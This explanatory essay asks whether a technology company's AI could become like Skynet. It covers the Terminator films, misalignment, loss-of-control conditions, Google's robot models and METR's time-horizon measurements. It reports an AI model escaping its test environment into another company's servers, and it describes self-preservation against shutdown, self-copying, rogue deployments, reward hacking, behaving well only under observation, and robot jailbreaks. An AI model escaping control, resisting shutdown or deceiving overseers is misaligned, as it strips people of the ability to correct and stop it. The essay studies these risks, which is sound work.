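# Could a technology company's AI research produce a system like Skynet, and how soon?

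## What Skynet is, and what a real system would need to resemble it

Skynet is the fictional artificial intelligence (AI) in the *Terminator* films. A technology company builds it for the United States military, but it turns on the people who run it, starts a nuclear war and then fights the survivors with its own machines. The name has become shorthand for any AI that escapes human control. It returned to the headlines in July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and July 22 was nicknamed "Skynet Day" as a result.

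Whether a real company with advanced AI, robots and military customers could produce something like Skynet depends on which of Skynet's features the system would need to share. Skynet is capable, disobedient and armed, and it can keep fighting after most of humanity is dead. Much of the rest of the story is there for dramatic effect.

### The story

*Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), a prose outline for the first film's screenplay, describes a computer that controlled bombers and missiles with nuclear, chemical and biological warheads. The computer "decided to have done with the folly that was Man" and turned the weapons of both sides on their makers. Patrol machines built by robots in automated factories then hunted the survivors through the ruins. In this draft, the cyborg assassin comes from 2026.

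In the finished 1984 film, as recounted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, the soldier Kyle Reese describes the enemy as a computer defence system that Cyberdyne Systems built for SAC-NORAD. That name combines the command that then ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles with the joint US-Canadian air defence command. Reese says the military connected the new system to everything and trusted it to run everything. He says it came to see all people as a threat, including those on the American side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* connects the plot with the mid-1980s, when computers were spreading and President Ronald Reagan was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield.

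In *Terminator 2* (1991), Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and stealth bombers fitted with its equipment fly without crews and with a perfect record. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997, and humans no longer make strategic defence decisions. Skynet becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

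The motive changes from version to version. The 1982 computer despises humanity, the 1984 one sees a threat, and the 1991 one is stopping its operators from shutting it down. Only the shutdown motive has much support among researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*, said, "Once we have machines that have a self-preservation goal, we are in trouble."

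### What the plot needs and what it adds

Of Skynet's traits, self-awareness, in the sense of an inner life, is the one a real system could most easily do without. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates consciousness from situational awareness, which is a model's ability to report facts about itself and recognise its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. A system with no experiences could still behave well under observation and differently elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, takes the same approach, for example by defining deception purely by a system's outputs and the false beliefs these produce in others.

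A system could also resemble Skynet without hating people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an advanced AI with the task of making as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. It has no hostility toward people, but they are in the way. Such a machine would be dangerous without being evil, so the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn's statement to TRT World that "Robots are not evil" is true but does not rule out this danger. The system would not need a humanoid robot either, because it would have little use for one if it already controlled missiles. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2021 that the film's cyborg was unlikely to become real for decades, if ever.

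The remaining requirements are capability, a goal that conflicts with people's, and access to force. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* raises a fair objection to the paper clip story, which is that it confuses intelligence with power. Factories need planning permission, interest groups go to court, and activists stand in front of bulldozers. This is a strong argument against a machine that has to gain all its power by cleverness, but a weaker one against Skynet, which was given its power. Congress had paid for it, the military had connected it, and the missiles were in their silos before its goals diverged from anyone's.

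Researchers' own scenarios differ from the film. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press survey that ran in the Los Angeles Times in September, describes four of the most widely discussed, none of which involves a robot army. Nuclear war is the closest to Skynet, but many researchers worry less about an AI that turns on humanity than about people or nations who use AI against their enemies. The second scenario is a bioweapon attack. RAND, an American research organisation, pictured people overseeing and carrying out an attack in which new pathogens spread in several places at once. The third is runaway AI, Bostrom's case of a system that harms people in pursuit of some other goal. The fourth is a takeover of the internet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned could become possible within months. A swarm of AI agents would spread through the world's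 computers with malicious software and might do billions of dollars in damage. Attacks on power grids, water systems and banks could kill people without threatening the species.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that such arguments "don't really hold water" and help the leading AI companies recruit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because of the danger, conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This vagueness weakens the case for worry. One remedy is to break the story into parts and look for evidence on each. That first requires some knowledge of how companies make these systems.

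### Models, agents and misalignment

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that fix the strength of each connection. Developers set the weights by training the model on data, rather than writing it line by line. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. Then, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model, for instance, predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce any error.

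This yields a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores its outputs and strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

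A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make an AI agent, developers add software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the use of a computer. The software also returns the result of each action to the model, which then produces the next action. A user states a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers have built agents for customer service, software engineering, scientific research and controlling robots.

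Training shapes an AI system's behaviour without directly specifying its goals, and developers still understand the inner workings of their models too poorly to confirm which goals they have learned. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend, and Bengio and colleagues give two ways this can happen. Sometimes the score used in training is a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In other cases the score is sound but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was in the same place in every level of a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had required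 the same behaviour during training, so watching the agent then could not have revealed which goal it had learned.

### Loss of control

An error that is harmless in a game-playing agent, such as missing a coin, matters much more in a system that can also keep people from correcting it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. In active loss of control, the systems themselves undermine human control, for example by disabling oversight or concealing what they do. In passive loss of control, people broadly adopt AI and rely on it so heavily for decisions and important social functions that they gradually lose control.

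Skynet is the standard example of the active kind, but *Terminator 2* also has a passive stage. The government removes human decisions from strategic defence weeks before the machine does anything hostile, which makes the later attack far more damaging.

Bengio and colleagues assess the risk of active loss of control by three factors: whether AI systems have sufficient capabilities, whether they tend to use them harmfully, and whether their deployment environment gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities, though these were improving. They also found that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

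### Six conditions

A comparison with Skynet needs a finer division than that. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, set out with an engineer and a mathematician to find how AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer names four requirements. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. Vermeer's list starts from an AI that is already at large. With a company as the starting point, and with outcomes short of extinction in view, six conditions cover the ground:

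1. The system can do long, difficult work without supervision. Skynet runs a continent's defences. A real counterpart would have to carry out projects lasting weeks or months and recover from its own mistakes along the way.
2. Its goals conflict with people's. Misalignment is one source of such goals. A person could also supply them, by designing or instructing a system to undermine human control.
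3. It escapes the control of the company that made it. It might copy itself to outside computers, as in *Terminator 3* (2003), where Skynet has spread over thousands of servers and leaves no central machine to destroy. It might also stay on the company's own computers and run there unnoticed.
4. It has means of force. These could be weapons, but also power grids, pathogens, or people whom it pays, deceives or threatens.
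5. It can survive without people, which means electricity, replacement chips and repairs with no human hands involved.
6. The human response fails. People notice too late, or they notice in time and still cannot stop it. In the first film's future this condition holds for decades and then gives way, when the human resistance destroys Skynet's defence grid in 2029.

### Three outcomes

A system could meet only some of these conditions, and the results would vary greatly in severity. The mildest would be a rogue deployment that does damage. The evaluation organisation METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This requires unsupervised competence, a conflicting goal and a lapse in the company's control, all to a modest degree, but no weapons. The agents could run on the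 company's own chips and electricity and do harm through any computers they could reach until someone shut them down. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026).

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people by force or otherwise, is much harder. The systems would need means of force, or some equivalent hold over people, and would have to outlast the response of governments and armies that know what is happening. They could still depend on human labour, as human rulers do, for instance by paying or coercing engineers to keep their power stations running. Even the Skynet of the 1984 film keeps some captives alive as slave labour.

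The most severe outcome requires all six conditions, because the system must also be able to survive without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described self-sufficient AI to Collier as AI systems together with factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them, which could keep maintaining themselves and growing in number if a plague killed every human. Self-sufficiency is not hostile in itself, since people might choose to build such an economy and remain in charge of it. After a takeover, though, the system would no longer depend on human workers, and people would lose their main source of bargaining power.

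It also affects whether a war like Skynet's could kill everyone. Vermeer's team concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team considered engineered pathogens a plausible route to extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and some communities would shut themselves off from infection. Killing everyone would therefore take further action after society had begun to collapse, when nobody was left to run the power stations or make spare parts for the machines.

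## What one technology company now holds

Companies, rather than governments or universities, build the most capable AI. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), even the best-funded American universities often have much less computing power than private industry. Some of these companies also have robots, and some sell to armed forces. Google was an early candidate for a real Cyberdyne because it bought a maker of military robots and a leading AI laboratory within two months in the winter of 2013–14.

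### Google's robot companies

Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013 and put Andy Rubin, who had overseen its Android phone system, in charge of them. They included Schaft, a Japanese start-up with a humanoid robot, and Industrial Perception, which made a vision system for loading and unloading trucks (Tobe, *Google robotics*, 2017). The best known was Boston Dynamics, which had worked mostly for the US Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA. Its BigDog was a four-legged robot meant to accompany soldiers and carry their loads. In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London company developing AI systems that learn for themselves. Fortune's *5 things you need to know about the coolest company Google owns* (2015) called Boston Dynamics part of "Google's robot army", but said the robots seemed designed to help people rather than hurt them.

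Google's plans were commercial. It would honour the existing army contracts but did not intend to keep supplying the Pentagon, according to PhoneArena's *Google buys Boston Dynamics*. Rubin wanted to start with manufacturing, such as electronics assembly, and saw a chance to automate everything from the supply chain to home delivery.

Rubin left, the group kept changing managers, and by late 2017 it had produced only research. Tobe quotes Bloomberg Businessweek's finding that none of the eight companies had robots in use outside the offices of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google had decided that Boston Dynamics' walking robots were too far from being marketable. Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017) reported that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had agreed in June 2017 to buy both Boston Dynamics and Schaft. SoftBank then backed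 out of the Schaft purchase, and Alphabet closed the team in 2018. VentureBeat's *Alphabet shuts down Schaft robotics team* did not attribute the closure to the engineering, since Schaft had been at the forefront of research on two-legged robots.

Boston Dynamics stayed in business under other owners. The carmaker Hyundai bought 80 percent of it for $880 million in 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor Group to take full control of Boston Dynamics*, and Hyundai's affiliates and executive chair acquired the last outside shares in 2026.

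So a rich company with good robots and good AI researchers could not quickly combine the two. One line of Google's work did last, in which a room of robot arms learned to grasp objects and pooled what they had learned. Google's present approach also relies on learning, and it is working again with Boston Dynamics, which it sold nine years ago. *Boston Dynamics opens pilot line for up to 1,000 Atlas robots* (Chea, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to put DeepMind's models into Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot.

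### Six companies in December 2026

Several other companies now have some of the same assets.

| Company | AI models | Data centres and chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Owns data centres; designs its own AI chips | Gemini Robotics models for partners' robots; driverless cars through its sister company Waymo |
| Tesla and Elon Musk's other companies | Grok | Own data centres; Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots | Optimus humanoid; self-driving cars |
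| Amazon | Nova | Owns data centres and rents them out; designs its own AI chips | A large fleet of warehouse robots |
| Meta | Llama and its successors | Owns data centres; designs some of its own chips | Research on humanoids |
| OpenAI | GPT | Relies largely on partners' data centres; designs chips with Broadcom | Research |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents most of its computing power, including from Amazon and Google | None of its own |

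The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the companies with the best AI are not always those with the most machinery. Musk's companies look most like Cyberdyne on paper, because one person controls their models, chips and humanoid robot. But Musk's forecast that 1,000 Optimus robots would be working in factories by the end of 2025 did not come true, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Google has the broadest collection of these technologies, although it depends on other companies for humanoid bodies.

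Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer personal agents that can act in a customer's accounts, for instance by handling email or a calendar. For now, these agents give a company's models much wider reach than robots do. A company can release a new version of an agent to every customer at once, but it has to manufacture each robot.

### How a model controls a robot

Most robots either repeat a fixed program or follow a remote operator. A vision-language-action model replaces both the program and the operator. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a series of commands to the robot's motors. During training, the model learns which movements suit a given view and instruction.

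It learns them from recordings of tasks, called episodes. Each episode contains what the robot sensed, what it did and how the task turned out. People produce many of the episodes by steering a robot remotely, and developers add videos and simulations.

Google divides the work between two models. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the first as a high-level brain that plans a task and passes the movements to the second, a vision-language-action model. The planning model breaks the instruction into steps, uses camera images to check whether each step has worked, and tries again if it has not. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, was told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked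 up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. The system could manage tasks that lasted several minutes and involved hundreds of decisions. That is a long time for a robot, but far short of the weeks or months of unsupervised work that a counterpart to Skynet would need.

A shortage of data is one reason for the gap. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes. One episode holds many images and movements, so the units are not directly comparable, but robotics has no ready-made source of data comparable to the text on the internet. Simulation is cheaper than recording real robots, but according to Stanford University's review, it often fails to reproduce the unpredictability of real surroundings.

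Developers can partly get around the shortage by using what a model learned on one robot to control another. Parada reports that a smaller Google model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### Google DeepMind's latest release

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Its main test outside the laboratory was a pilot with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts to trays, in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96 percent of the time and corrected some gaps in the trays without help, according to Infobae's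 *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

A robot doing useful work in a car factory is an advance on anything Google's 2013 purchases achieved under its ownership. But a 96 percent success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. If each step succeeded 96 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected any mistakes, a job of 10 steps would succeed about 66 percent of the time and a job of 50 steps only 13 percent. The robot's ability to correct itself improves these odds, but how much depends on which mistakes it notices. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the last 4 percent would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the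 ability to do many different tasks.

DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than that of earlier versions, and it worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

The version released in July often failed at some kinds of handwork. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands. The robot's success rate was 92 percent at unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent at screwing one in, 44 percent at tying a rubbish bag and 40 percent at closing a ziplock bag. Even doubling the ziplock figure would bring it only to 80 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the "human-level dexterity" advertised on Google DeepMind's product page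 *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

The July version also could not do just any task a person asked of it. Engadget pointed out that Google had trained it specifically for every task in its demonstration video. According to XYZ's Polish report *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI*, Rao said at the time that the robots moved slowly because they had to stop and think, and that they learned much less efficiently than people, who can adapt after a single mistake. The November version is faster and more reliable, but neither the factory pilot nor the laboratory results show a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar workshop and repair the equipment.

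The new release also connects robots more closely to Google's general-purpose AI by having Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, supervise the robot's decisions. To test this arrangement, DeepMind published a set of jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a system's rules, in this case to make a robot do something dangerous. Infobae reports that the system with Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the planning model released in July. UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent. Both reports show a large improvement in resisting human misuse, but this is little evidence of how safe the robot would be if the supervising model had harmful goals of its own, because that model could approve the dangerous action.

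Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so there is a delay between what the robot's cameras see and how it responds. Google can also easily cut a robot off from the model, as long as it still controls the servers. A model that runs on the robot itself doesn't have this delay, but it can keep working even if Google cuts the connection.

### What no company owns

In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, Apptronik built the robot's body, Google supplied the model and Mercedes-Benz owned the factory. Google and its rivals design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to specialists, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Some data centres have their own generators or power plants, but most also draw on public grids. Other businesses run most of the mines, refineries and transport that supply all of this.

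In the *Terminator* films, Cyberdyne makes nearly everything itself, and the machines later have their own factories. A real company's AI could not gain control of a complete supply chain just by taking over the company. It would still need chips, spare parts and electricity from other organisations, which could notice something wrong and stop deliveries. This makes the last and most severe outcome, a system that survives without people, much harder to reach from inside one company.

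Divided ownership offers less protection against the other outcomes, because an AI system can control a machine without owning it. Google intends its robot models to work in robots of every shape and size, and Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics all have access to the latest model. If that model had a harmful goal, the same fault could affect robots from all three companies at once.

### Pressures for and against autonomy

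Companies have strong commercial reasons to remove human operators. A robot that needs a full-time remote operator saves little labour. New Atlas' *Enterprise-grade Atlas humanoids heading for Hyundai factories* reports that Atlas can already work under a remote operator, from a tablet or fully autonomously. Only the autonomous mode allows one person to oversee many machines. Employers may not have to dismiss anyone to automate. CNA's *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full* reports that Hyundai's South Korean union expects about 2,000 of its members to retire each year until 2032, and calculates that its membership would fall by about 40 percent if the company hired no replacements. Armed forces have a further reason to want autonomy, since electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

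Companies are also under pressure to move fast. Boston Dynamics lost 626.6 billion won on revenue of 136 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. It is preparing for a possible stock market listing around 2029 or 2030. Musk has promised $10 trillion in sales from Optimus. Google released its last two robot models little more than three months apart, and sped up the work by using Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations and investigate why tasks failed.

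Customers are more cautious, because an unreliable robot can hold up an entire production line. Hyundai plans to use Atlas to sort parts from 2028 and, once it has proved reliable, to assemble components from 2030. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Chea that factories were the right place to begin because robots were still expensive and had to become safe before they entered people's homes. Price is also a serious obstacle. According to Stanford University's review, average selling prices for humanoids were up to $200,000 in 2024, and other kinds of robot do many of the same jobs better.

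Liability and reputation add to this caution. A mistake by a heavy, human-sized robot could kill someone, and its maker could then expect lawsuits, investigations and cancelled orders. Workers can also resist. Hyundai's union held partial strikes in July 2026 during a wage dispute in which it also demanded job security.

These restraints all work best against failures that people can see. Mercedes-Benz would soon notice a bracket in the wrong place. It would get no such warning if a system worked perfectly throughout the pilot but had learned the wrong goal, like the game-playing agent that seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. A customer choosing on reliability alone might even prefer that system to a less reliable one with sound goals. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of damages gives it good reason to prevent a fatal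 factory accident, but little additional reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

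## How well AI agents work alone, and whether AI research can speed itself up

Google's robots can work for several minutes without help. AI agents that act only on computers can handle much longer jobs, so a company's AI will probably do long, difficult work unsupervised in software before it does so with machinery. How soon this happens depends on how fast agents are improving and whether they can speed up that improvement by doing AI research themselves.

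### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI agents work alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures task length by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish a set of self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of unusually slow attempts. Some tasks have no reliable times, and for those METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

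An AI agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. METR checks these runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not want. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is exactly one half, so H is the time horizon. The same curve also gives a shorter horizon for 80 percent success.

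The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also cannot make a long task by adding up short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

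By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models, and METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It added harder tasks for its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour.

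### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about 9 months, around September 2027. It will reach a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) gave a much slower long-run doubling time of six to seven months and an extrapolation in which the horizon reaches month-long tasks in 2030.

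An error in today's horizon would have little effect on these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings and would shift the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, the analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the true doubling time could be different.

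The forecast depends mainly on whether the recent pace lasts. If the doubling time changed to seven months, month-long tasks would be 18 months away and year-long tasks more than three and a half years away.

AI agents' recent progress could slow down because developers achieved it through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. A project that lasts months gives much less frequent feedback, and people may disagree about whether it has succeeded.

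Some past growth in time horizons may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Outside that range, difficulty rose more regularly with length. It is unknown whether this continues for tasks that take months. METR called speculation about such horizons "fraught", partly because people usually do months-long work together, while all the tasks in its suite at the time were self-contained.

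The trend could also accelerate. An AI that could do everything people can would not fall behind them at any task length, so its time horizon would in effect be infinite. Reaching that point would eventually require the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. METR accepts that this is a good argument, but there is little data on when the change would begin. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up can move the forecast arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

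### Why half the time is not enough

Few employers would leave a worker alone with an important job at a 50 percent chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length. Under this model, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a 27-hour task would have an 80 percent chance only on tasks of less than 9 hours, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. It cannot measure reliability at 99 percent because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

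In practice, an agent's failures are less random than they are in the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at how it did on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Retrying, or running more copies, would help only with the rest. A system with a plan of many steps could therefore get stuck on a step it cannot do.

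METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too contrived to show much about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. A computer can score every task, few involve scarce resources, few penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. An AI system at odds with people would face these difficulties, because its opponents would react and one mistake could expose it.

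When METR studied AI companies' internal models early in 2026, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Judgement was still a weakness in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models are improving on tasks that are hard to score too, so this lag may not be permanent.

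The lag is larger for some kinds of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do in the companies' own research, and these are much lower than METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, while an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

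The gap between benchmark tasks and real work is smaller at 50 percent success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of around two hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's benchmark. If both horizons grew at METR's pace, agents' performance on OpenAI's real work would lag their benchmark performance by a little over a year.

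Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. That may be right for tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, but OpenAI's other figures show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October they had a higher success rate on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

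### Paid projects

A test built from freelance work avoids some of these problems. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had been paid to do. An agent passes only if its result is judged at least as good as the professional's, so it has to deliver finished work that a client could accept. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model passed on 41.3 percent at high effort, while Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21 percent.

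A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a computer can score. But the best agent still fails on most projects, and someone has to check which ones. In a freelance project, the client has also already decided what needs doing. A system pursuing its own aims over months would have to set its own tasks, notice when its plan was failing and change it. Neither the index nor the time horizon directly measures the ability to do this.

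### The self-improvement loop

Extrapolations like the one above assume that AI progress happens at a steady rate. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems, could change that rate. A company would run many copies of its best model as researchers. They would propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and keep the changes that worked. The resulting model would be a better researcher, or cheap enough to run in larger numbers, and would carry out the next round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each round is faster than the one before, they call it an intelligence explosion.

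Rounds may not get faster, because good ideas run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Nobody can discover these again, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

A short calculation can show which effect is stronger. Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the total research effort so far. Suppose A is proportional to R^r. To double A, the company must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the rate of research effort is proportional to A, so it doubles each time A doubles. Each doubling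 therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, this ratio is about 0.89 and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, it is about 1.35 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the work. The gap between the two cases soon becomes very large. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
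|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |

If r is 1.2, the formula gives an endless series of doublings within about four and a half years. Real software would reach some limit first, because a given chip can only do so much.

Estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out either future. In a 2025 model of the loop, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but notes that the data are limited and the models simplified. It also concludes that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close.

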